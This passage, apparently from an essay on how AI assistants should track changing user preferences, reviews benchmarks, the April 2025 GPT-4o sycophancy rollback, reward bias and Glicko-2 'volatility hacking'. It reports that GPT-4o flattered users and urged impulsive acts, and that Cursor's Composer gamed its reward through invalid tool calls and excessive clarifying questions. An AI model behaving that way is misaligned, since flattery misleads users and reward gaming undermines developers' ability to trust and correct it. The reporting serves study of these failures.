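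One test of the method used PRISM, a dataset of about 1,500 people's ratings of responses from 21 language models. Drift was simulated by inverting half the users' ratings. After ten passes through the data, the method's average rating was 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the step that restores uncertainty, it was 0.616. A system without exploration, which always picked the response with the highest predicted rating, scored 0.601. Restoring uncertainty for all features at a rate of 1% per interaction gave 0.581. With stable preferences, the method scored 0.681 and the system without exploration 0.684, a difference that chance could explain.

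The advantage may not carry over to real use. A real user doesn't give the same ratings ten times, and after one pass the lead over the system without exploration was only 0.4 points and not statistically significant. The experiment also reversed all of a person's preferences at once, so it did not test the case the method was designed for, in which one preference changes and the others stay the same. When preferences drifted over three passes and then settled, restoring uncertainty selectively added only 0.2 points.

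The trigger is also a weak test of whether the user's preferences have changed. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy report that it goes off in about 40% of interactions, but steady noise alone would produce a similar rate, since somewhat under half of ordinary errors exceed their running average. The uncertainty it restores affects only which responses the system tries next. The network that predicts the ratings trains on up to 2,000 of the most recent ones, all weighted equally, whether or not the user has changed.

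## How well assistants notice that a user has changed

Discounting and selective forgetting both depend on new ratings, but an assistant that talks with someone every day often learns the cause of a change before those ratings arrive. If Ruth mentions a new job, for example, her assistant already has reason to doubt its picture of her. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models act on such hints. They also surveyed people about how often events in their lives change what they like.

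### How often life events change preferences

The survey followed 160 people for 13 weeks and produced 83,024 ratings. About every two weeks, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to competitive environments, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those. In the next round, they reported whether they had done it and rated the same six again.

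For 470 events that happened or were under way, participants gave all the ratings. After 17.5% of these events, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points (95% interval 13% to 22%). The result depends heavily on how large a move has to be to count:

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events after which two to five preferences moved |
| --- | --- |
| 1 point | 70% |
| 2 points | 46% |
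| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 7% |

As with the kidney choices, some of this movement must be noise. The natural comparison is with people whose planned event fell through, but Li and colleagues don't report a rate for them or for ordinary fortnights without an event. The survey therefore doesn't show how much of the 17.5% the events caused. The researchers have released the data, so others could make the comparison.

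If random scatter were the same for every rating and just large enough for 17.5% of events to qualify at three points, about 70% would qualify at two points and fewer than 2% at four. The actual figures are 46% and 7%, so the large moves were concentrated in particular events or people. Either real changes or a few careless participants would produce that pattern.

In every survey, participants also predicted their own future ratings. Some psychologists argue that adults underestimate how much their preferences will change. *You'll change more than I will* (Renoult, Kopp and colleagues, 2016) addresses this claim. If they are right, asking Ruth before she starts the job what she will want afterwards won't help much. The participants' predictions could test the claim, but Li and colleagues don't report how accurate they were.

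The participants were an unusual group. All but one of those who gave their age were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They also picked six preferences that they expected the event to affect, so the rate for preferences in general is probably lower.

### Six months of simulated conversation

Real chat logs don't record when or why a preference changed, so Li and colleagues simulated 360 users with language models. Each user has six months of conversations with an assistant, about 4,300 turns. A life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a figure based on the survey. When preferences do change, two to five related ones change together. The user mentions the event without saying what they now prefer, although later conversations sometimes reveal it.

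One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she likes the assistant to comfort her with stories and imagery. Over the next two months she goes through several events, including a fire at the restaurant and a national heritage award, and comes to prefer step-by-step plans. In December she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for "a confidence jolt". The model being tested has to choose among five replies. The correct one gives her three steps for the next day. Another describes a lone advocate walking to City Hall at dawn, in the style she used to like.

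There are 4,245 such questions, and 59% of them concern a preference that has changed. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models all answered wrongly without the full history. This removes questions with obvious answers, but it also lowers scores, sometimes below the 20% expected from random guessing. The scores are useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often an assistant would fail a real user.

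Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models, at 52.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.2% and GPT-5 scored 13.5%. Ten models scored below 20%.

When a preference had changed and a model answered wrongly, it chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. All 25 models exceeded 25%, 23 of them by a statistically significant margin. The effect is small, however, at about three extra outdated answers per hundred questions about changed preferences.

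It also came almost entirely from one part of the benchmark. Three different models had written the conversations and questions, and the results differ a lot between them:

| Model that wrote the questions | Questions | Share of wrong answers that were the outdated reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 981 | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 24.6% |

The way o3 wrote its questions may make the outdated reply attractive. With a looser filter, the outdated reply accounted for 54% of wrong answers, but Li and colleagues measured that version against the o3 questions, so this result doesn't show that the effect is general.

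Models were also only slightly less accurate when a preference had changed (25.1%) than when it had not (27.9%), so most of their errors had little to do with change.

More worryingly, the models' choices hardly followed the evidence. In about two thirds of the histories, the user had expressed the new preference more often than the old one. A system that counted mentions would do better on those histories than on the rest. But on the questions by o3, average accuracy was 21% when the new preference was more frequent and 34% when the old one was. The questions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same reversal, while those by Gemini 3 Flash showed a small difference in the expected direction. No single learning rate would describe this behaviour well.

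### Telling the model about the change

Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 of the questions. The newest Claude model with a score is still Opus 4.5.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

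Cutting the history to the relevant conversations didn't help, so its length was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. As a control, the researchers instead added a sentence about clearing out an email inbox. This didn't change GPT-6 Astra's score but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points, so nearly half of Gemini's gain may have nothing to do with the stated preference.

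GPT-6 Astra got half the questions wrong even when the user had announced the change. Some of those errors occurred because the style of a reply was sometimes hard to identify. When the models read one reply at a time and named its style, both were right about 82% of the time.

People found the inference fairly easy. Three annotators saw the old preference, the conversation about the event and a list of five possible preferences, and a majority picked the intended one for 87% of the 60 questions. Their task was simpler than the models', because they chose among labels instead of full replies and had no long history to read.

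Changes that users state outright are easier for current models, at least in simple cases. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had models read a text that repeatedly changed a value, then asked for the current one. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 questions correctly, while GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of them. Newer models often failed when the updates depended on one another. After reading logs of 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both were right every time when they saw a snapshot of the final state.

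A model can make these errors even when it still retains the current value. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the current value from the internal activity of two smaller open models. When the models answered with an old value, the classifier still gave the current one an average probability of more than 80%. However, the older values received more of the models' attention.

### Memory tools

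Developers often treat personalization as a matter of finding the right memory, but this approach has difficulty with life events. Li and colleagues replaced the full history with the ten turns that a search ranked most relevant to the question. Claude Opus 4.5's score on questions about changed preferences fell from 52% to between 40% and 42%. A standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, below the 22.1% expected from picking turns at random. A message about a diagnosis or a promotion shares few words with a question about how to phrase encouragement.

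Tools that build a memory as conversations arrive did no better. With Mem0, GPT-4.1 scored 19.9%, compared with 19.3% when given the full history. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon took notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any changed preference. Working from those notes, they scored 21.5% and 42.0%, well below their scores from reading the conversations directly.

A second benchmark suggests where memory tools go wrong. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark implicitly invalidates an earlier one. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, it recognized that the old one no longer held 92% of the time if asked directly, but objected only 30% of the time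 if the question assumed the old fact was still true. For knock-on effects like the cyclist's, the figures were 69% and 14%.

Most memory tools scored below 10%, and the best existing one, LightMem, scored 17.8%. Chao and colleagues found that when the new remark arrived, LightMem retrieved the old memory in 60.5% of cases but marked only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update. Its learning rate was therefore close to zero when it should have revised what it had stored about the user.

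Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that reviews old memories as soon as new information arrives. It also checks facts that may depend on the one that changed, so after news of an injury it reviews memories about exercise and travel. It can keep an old memory, retire it, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. On a benchmark the same researchers created, the prototype scored 68.0% with GPT-4o mini, compared with 8.7% for the model alone. Most of the gain came from recognizing outdated facts. On ordinary requests that required the new information, such as a request for a commuting plan, it scored 32% for direct changes and 43% for knock-on changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55%.

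### Learning from wins and losses

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested how models respond to direct feedback, rather than to indirect evidence such as life events. In each of 250 rounds, a model chose one of two planets and won or lost 100 coins. At first one planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%. Later the odds could reverse or become even. They changed once the model had mostly chosen the planet the experimenters had set as the target, or after 16 rounds if it hadn't. The experimenters warned the model that the better planet might change several times.

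The ranges in the table cover two versions of the game, one in which the odds changed in a fixed order and one in which the order was random.

| Player | Switched after a loss | Rounds spent on the old choice after a change | Wins in 250 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20–27 | 84–118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21–24% | 7–10 | 126–136 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21–24% | 7–11 | 120–131 |
| People | 50% | 3 | 137 |

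The human figures come from a separate task, so differences between the two tasks may explain some of the gap. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning first.

Switching rarely after a loss can be reasonable, because even the better planet loses one round in five. Suppose a player is 90% sure that their planet still wins 80% of the time, and splits the remaining 10% equally between even odds and reversed odds. After one loss, they should still be about 73% sure, and should stay. If the odds change about every ten rounds, a second loss in a row makes the other planet a slightly better bet. By this standard, people may switch too readily.

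The long persistence is better evidence of rigidity, but the figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 are inflated. Its averages of 20 and 27 rounds must span more than one change in the odds, because no set of odds lasted more than 16 rounds. Some of the later changes made the old choice a good one again.

Wang and colleagues note that rigid models can still score well. In the random version, Gemini 3 Flash won almost as often as people did. A player who chose by coin flip would win 125 rounds on average, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won fewer than that in both versions. Because chance alone wins so many rounds, total wins barely distinguish a flexible player from a rigid one.

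The researchers also fitted a delta rule with separate learning rates for wins and losses. The loss rates were about 0.03 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.11 for GPT-5.2 and 0.26 for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 0.76 for people. These estimates depend on which learning rule is fitted. When the researchers let each outcome also change the value of the planet not chosen, Gemini's loss rate fell to about 0.15 and the human rate to 0.50.

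*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, fitted learning rates to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 in a game whose odds never changed. The rates ran from 0.09 to 0.22 when both planets paid equally often and from 0.17 to 0.33 when one was better. Low rates are appropriate when the odds are fixed, but Gemini and GPT had similar rates, between 0.11 and 0.26, in the later game where the odds kept changing. People in the 2007 experiment learned faster when the odds became volatile. The two LLM studies used different model versions, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

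Other experiments make language models look more flexible. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), a single error could reveal that all the rules had reversed. On the trial after that error, the models were right about 80% of the time and people more than 90%. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that five models often outperformed people on a set of tasks that included adapting to changed rules.

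Instructions can also reduce some of the rigidity. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave AI agents several interchangeable groups of tools and silently changed which group worked. Ye measured the share of calls that went to the working group after each change, then multiplied these shares to get a score. GPT-5.5 scored 0.14, partly because it kept calling other groups alongside the working one. Ye then told the agents to reuse the last tool that had succeeded and to switch after a failure. This raised GPT-5.5's score to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, while two less capable models barely improved. Developers could give an assistant a similar rule about a user's preferences, but a user's dissatisfaction is a much less clear signal than a tool failure.

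### Treating an event as a reason for doubt

Even a model that handled wins and losses perfectly could not detect a change until after a loss. Hierarchical volatility models have the same limitation, because they raise their learning rates only after surprising feedback. The volatile Kalman filter, for example, gave Ruth's first zero only an ordinary weight. If she had mentioned her new job the day before, a better system would have given that zero more weight.

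The Kalman filter can take such news into account with one extra term. On the day of the event, the uncertainty about Ruth's taste becomes

p = w + q + event variance

where w is the previous uncertainty and q the usual daily volatility. The survey gives a rough idea of how large the new term should be. In the 17.5% of events that counted, an average of 2.6 of the six preferences moved, so any one of them had about an 8% chance of a large move. The average move of 3.64 points corresponds to about 6 points on Ruth's scale from 0 to 10. The expected squared jump is therefore about 0.076 × 6.07², or 2.8.

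That would raise the weight of Ruth's next rating from 0.095 to 0.74. Much of the movement in the survey may have been noise, but even if three quarters of it was, the weight would still be 0.45, with an event variance of 0.7. At that weight, a first rating of zero would lower the estimate from 8 to about 4.4, whereas the volatile filter lowered it by less than a point.

A false alarm does little harm. The news alone doesn't move the estimate, which stays at 8 until Ruth rates something. If her taste hasn't changed, the weight drops to 0.31 for the second rating and 0.24 for the third, so the estimate fluctuates for a few days and then settles. The system should add this doubt only to preferences that the event could plausibly affect. If Ruth starts a new job, for example, the system has reason to reconsider how long she wants its answers to be, but not whether she is vegetarian.

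The hard part is recognizing which events affect which preferences. A language model is well suited to this because it can use general knowledge about jobs, illnesses and moves. It could estimate the event variance and leave a simple filter to do the updating. None of the memory tools that Li and colleagues tested works this way, though CUPMEM's "unknown" label comes closest.

### Guessing the new preference or asking

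HorizonBench requires a model to work out which new preference the event produced, not just doubt the old one, and accepts only one answer. A real restaurant owner who had been through a fire might want step-by-step plans, or more comfort than before. The annotators' agreement only partly answers this objection. It shows that people draw the same conclusion from a story that a language model wrote to imply a particular change, but real people may not change in the way such stories suggest.

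In the survey, most of the preferences that participants linked to an event did not change by a large amount, so the old preference is still the best single guess after a typical event. Most questions in the benchmark, however, concern changed preferences, so training an assistant to do well on it might make the assistant drop old preferences too readily.

An apparent change in preference may also reflect only the user's current situation. *Beyond Static Profiles* (Gao, Huang and colleagues) distinguishes stable preferences from ones that depend on context. Mei Ling might want a checklist the night before a debate and a story the following week. Both preferences could be lasting, and a system that replaced one with the other would be wrong on one of the two occasions.

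When an assistant doubts that the old preference still holds but can't tell what the new one is, asking a short question is often best, but the benchmark doesn't include that option. If the old style has a 60% chance of still being right, keeping it fails 40% of the time. Asking is then worthwhile if a question would bother the user less than 40% as much as a badly pitched answer. That will often be true for a long report but rarely for a one-line reply.

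*AskStream* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that watch live video, rewards asking clarifying questions. Under its rules, when a request rests on an outdated preference, the model should ask about the specific detail in doubt, as long as the answer would settle what the user means. It should not make the user restate all their preferences.

People seem open to such questions. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions described outdated details that were still treated as current, such as a cold from weeks earlier. One said of a passing mood that "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough". Nobody argued against being asked before the companion used a memory, but the researchers caution that this doesn't mean people want to confirm every use. The assistant would probably learn more from asking Ruth once, in her first week at the new job, whether she still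 wants short answers than from several days of ratings.

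## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: too much weight on short-term approval

When an assistant asks Ruth what she wants, she can think before she answers. Most feedback that reaches developers is given more quickly. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, and in April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on those clicks to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

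OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

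The April update also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The new model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

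### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that testers preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

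Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company says none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, and it released the update because users seemed happy. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that OpenAI's biggest miss was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers.

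The A/B test was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If users give flattering answers more thumbs-up ratings in training, they will favour those answers in a test too. The good result was therefore not the independent confirmation it appeared to be. Only the expert testers judged the model by a different standard.

Testing the changes one at a time could not have settled the matter either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, and that the combined reward favours the frank one by 1 point. Two changes each cut that lead by 0.6. If β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model in DPO's derivation, is 0.2, the best model gives the frank answer 99% of the time before the changes, 88% with either change alone, and 27% with both.

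### Why more ratings would not have helped

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to having "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI does not describe this as a learning-rate problem, but choosing the weight of a reward signal and choosing a learning rate both mean deciding how far a piece of evidence should change the system's behaviour. In this case the evidence was plentiful and arrived quickly, but it reflected what pleased people in the moment more than what they would want on reflection. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the weights, and because the update combined several changes, outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

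That kind of error is a bias, and it behaves quite differently from noise. Suppose Ruth, thinking it over a week later, would give frank answers a 7 and flattering ones a 5. In the moment, flattery earns an extra 2.5 points, so her ratings average 7 for frank answers and 7.5 for flattering ones, with a noise variance of 1. A system that compares the two averages will usually get them the wrong way round, and more data makes it worse:

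| Ratings of each style | Chance that the system ranks flattery higher |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 64% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 25 | 96% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% |

No learning rate removes the error, because at any rate the estimate for flattery centres on 7.5 instead of 5.

A hierarchical volatility model wouldn't detect the problem, because it responds to surprising ratings. Once the estimate reaches 7.5, Ruth's ratings match the model's predictions. A constant bias also cancels out of the differences between neighbouring ratings, so the formulas for volatility and noise give the same values with or without it. Asking her to rate the same answer twice in one day wouldn't reveal the bias either, because she would enjoy the flattery both times.

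If Ruth eventually tired of the flattery, her ratings would fall and a volatility model would respond. But by then she would have had weeks of bad answers, and the model would treat the drop as a change in her taste when it had actually misinterpreted her earlier ratings.

Differences between people may also have played a part in the incident. The A/B testers liked the update, while ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about it right away. Some of this could be because people enjoyed the flattery at first and then found it irritating, but some people may also enjoy flattery more than others. OpenAI acknowledged that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users. If a user really does prefer a warmer assistant, that preference should be stored in their profile rather than trained into the weights that all users share.

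### How much flattery comes from feedback

There is a theoretical case for blaming feedback. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), assuming developers have unlimited comparisons, so noise has no effect. They prove that if raters favour answers that endorse a user's mistake, the learned reward will too, and training will then make such answers more common, at least while the model stays close to the starting model.

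A small bias in raters' choices can have a large effect on the trained model. If raters pick the agreeing answer over the correct one 60% of the time, the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model is 0.41. With a starting model that agrees with the mistake 20% of the time and β again at 0.2, the trained model will agree about 65% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is, using questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30–40% of the questions. On the rest, the corrections scored higher, and choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made the model less sycophantic.

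They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since that person may share the mistake. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from that person, whereas hired annotators often judge answers to other people's prompts. Nobody has tested the conjecture on a product like ChatGPT, but it is a good reason to give thumbs ratings less weight than annotators' comparisons.

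However, most sycophancy probably begins before models are trained on feedback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages of three open models, using three benchmarks. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

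These results don't contradict OpenAI's explanation, because Yang and colleagues studied open training recipes, not a reward signal from a chatbot's live users. They do suggest that removing the thumbs signal would leave a good deal of sycophancy in place. That fits the rollback, which restored a version from late March, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic.

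### Checking quick ratings against slower ones

A developer who suspects that quick ratings are biased can still use them, but needs something to compare them with. Suppose OpenAI had 10,000 quick ratings of a style of answer and 25 considered ones, collected a week later, all with a noise variance of 1. If OpenAI ignored bias, the Kalman filter's rule would give the quick ratings 99.8% of the weight because there are so many of them. If it allowed for an unknown bias with a variance of 1, shared by all the quick ratings, their weight would drop to about 4%, and adding another million quick ratings would hardly change that.

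The calculation assumes that the considered ratings are free of the same bias. The developer could measure the bias by collecting both kinds of rating from the same people for the same answers.

A slower measure isn't necessarily better. It takes longer to observe whether people return each day than to collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the flattering version of GPT-4o did better on both, perhaps because people come back to be flattered. It would be more useful to check results, such as whether the advice worked.

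In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI classifiers to study more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a breakup message. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

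When the transcript showed that someone had acted against their own values, approval was well below average, partly because the classifier used expressions of regret as one sign of such cases. When someone had adopted a false belief, approval stayed above average. A follow-up question might therefore reveal that Ruth regrets a message her assistant wrote for her, but it won't reveal a false belief she still holds, so developers also need to check the assistant's answers against the facts.

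Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model, which Anthropic-style training uses to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Using it to select the best of up to 32 answers did not much change the share of harmful ones. A broader reward can apparently offset some of the bias in raw approval, though this one did not make harmful answers much less common. The researchers call for training that accounts for long-term outcomes.

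### What a rollback can undo

OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it still had the previous model. This is a strong reason to keep old versions ready, especially when an update changes the weights for everyone at once. A developer who can go back within a day can reasonably risk trying changes whose effects are hard to predict.

But how long users are exposed also depends on how soon someone notices the problem. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, after less than a week. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. That monitoring did not depend on user approval, so it could catch a fault that approval ratings might have missed.

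Rolling back an update also loses its other improvements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back no further than the March version, which was also sycophantic, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If OpenAI had released the personality change separately, it could have reversed only that change.

A fault can spread to another model before its cause is found. In 2026 OpenAI traced its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal that favoured it, and removed the signal. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it had the habit too. A rollback also cannot undo any effect that the model has already had on its users' beliefs or preferences.

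### What developers have done since

After the incident, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as sycophancy or deception even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, offer volunteers an early trial, and announce even subtle updates. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI also said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

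By August, OpenAI had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, according to *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. It also remained under commercial pressure. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

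OpenAI still trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. In that month's release notes, OpenAI credited user feedback for changes to the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant. Less than two weeks later, another update cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reports that in May an OpenAI research lead listed sycophancy among the areas improved in a new version of that model, so the company was still working on the problem a year after the GPT-4o update.

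Cursor, which makes a coding tool, updates its model far more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each version must first pass a set of tests. In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether someone keeps an edit is better evidence than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because it reflects what they did with the work. But if a bug takes a week to surface, Cursor may have released more than 30 new versions by then.

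Live training has also rewarded the wrong behaviour at Cursor. The company used to discard examples in which its model Composer made an invalid tool request, such as a faulty command to read a file. Training then favoured invalid requests on tasks Composer was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. At another point, Composer avoided risky edits by asking more and more clarifying questions, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

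Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, in which a model that cheats gets a higher score. The GPT-4o update only partly supports this. Users objected within days, but the A/B testers had already approved the update. Cursor expects its feedback to become clearer but less frequent as its models take on longer tasks, because users will judge finished work instead of single edits.

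## Glicko-2: a volatility estimate that players learned to inflate

The users who gave GPT-4o's flattery a thumbs-up were rating it honestly, but people can also give feedback to change what a system does next. If the system sets its learning rate from that feedback, they can push its estimate directly, or make the system more sensitive first and then push the estimate. Players of competitive games have used the second method against Glicko-2, which many game and chess sites use to rate skill.

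Glickman, who invented Glicko-2, wanted ratings to change more than usual when a player's results stop matching their rating, because the player may have suddenly improved (*The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, 2000). Hierarchical volatility models use the same reasoning. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021) explains that Glicko-2 assumes each player's skill follows a random walk and predicts winners with the Bradley–Terry model. Replacing players with answers and games with comparisons between answers gives a preference model that estimates how fast preferences are changing.

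Researchers already use Glicko systems in work on AI. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) applies the original Glicko, which has no volatility estimate, to head-to-head contests between language models. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) takes its chess puzzle difficulty labels from Lichess, a site that rates puzzles as if they were opponents.

### How Glicko-2 updates a rating

Glicko-2 keeps three numbers for each player: a rating μ, the typical error φ of that rating, and a volatility σ, the typical size of the changes in the player's skill. In the Kalman filter's notation, φ² is w and σ² is q. One unit on this scale equals about 174 of the points that players see. The system processes games in batches, and *Easy2Hard-Bench* gives the equations for each batch.

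The system first uses the ratings to calculate E, the player's chance of winning each game. If we leave out a correction for opponents whose own ratings are uncertain, the next two quantities are

v = 1 / (sum over games of E(1 − E))

Δ = v × (sum over games of (result − E))

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Δ is the prediction error, expressed as the rating change that these games alone would suggest, and v is its noise variance. The new volatility σ′ depends on whether Δ² is larger or smaller than expected:

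ln(σ′² / σ²) = τ² × σ′² × (Δ² − φ² − v − σ′²) / (2(φ² + v + σ′²)²)

The operator chooses the constant τ, which limits how quickly volatility can change. The last step rearranges into the Kalman filter's rule, with v as the noise:

K = (φ² + σ′²) / (φ² + σ′² + v)

new rating = old rating + K × Δ

The weak point is v, which Glicko-2 calculates from the predicted odds without testing whether the player is more erratic than those odds imply. Like the volatile Kalman filter, Glicko-2 does not estimate noise separately, so it attributes erratic results to changing skill.

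The table shows what happens when an established player with a volatility of 0.06, a common starting value, plays five games against equally rated opponents. The expected value of Δ² is 0.86, and τ is 0.5. The last column shows the gain for a player whose volatility has settled at 0.18, three times the starting value.

| Result | Δ² | Change in volatility | Points gained | Points gained at triple volatility |
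| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 | 4.00 | +0.10% | 23 | 63 |
| 4–1 | 1.44 | +0.02% | 14 | 38 |
| 3–2 | 0.16 | −0.02% | 5 | 13 |

### Farming volatility in Pokémon Go

In 2020 a Reddit post described how players of Pokémon Go's battle league had exploited this. Norbe.7630 (2021) copied the post to a Guild Wars 2 forum. A player first loses on purpose until their rating is far below their real skill. Their opponents are then so weak that the player can win or lose at will. They win every game in one set and lose every game in another, which keeps their rating roughly level while the volatility climbs. Then they start playing to win. Ratings change much faster than volatility does, so most of the extra volatility remains when they return to their true level, and a lucky streak then carries them far above it.

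Bodwin and Zhang (2022), in *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems*, call this "volatility hacking" and describe the player as alternating wins and losses. The wins and losses have to alternate by whole sets, because a player who alternates from game to game finishes each set 3–2 or 2–3, which lowers the volatility.

The exploit is also slow. By the formula above, tripling the volatility with perfect sets takes about 500 sets at τ = 0.5 and fewer than 90 at τ = 1.2, the top of the reasonable range given in a comment in gno.land's *glicko2.gno*, an open implementation of Glicko-2. Nobody outside Niantic, the game's developer, seems to know which settings it used. The post criticizes Niantic for not being open about its ratings, and Ebtekar, writing as EbTech on the programming-contest site Codeforces, says only that they "seem to be based on Glicko-2". The equations establish the mechanism,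 but the exact size of its effect in Pokémon Go is unknown.

Batching games contributes to the problem. Lichess rates games one at a time, and *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, an opinion piece by a contributor to the site, argues that batches would limit abuse better. I expect batches to make this exploit easier, since a single game against an equal opponent gives Δ² = 4 and v = 4.

Δ² is then slightly below its expected value whoever wins, so the volatility falls. To inflate the volatility, a cheat would have to lose games as the favourite, which is slower and easier to spot.

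Ebtekar and Liu trace the same flaw to TopCoder, a programming-contest site whose rating system also tracks a volatility. TopCoder's volatility measures how widely a player's performances vary, and a higher value makes the rating change more. In a Kalman filter, wide variation around a steady skill counts as noise, which should make the rating change less.

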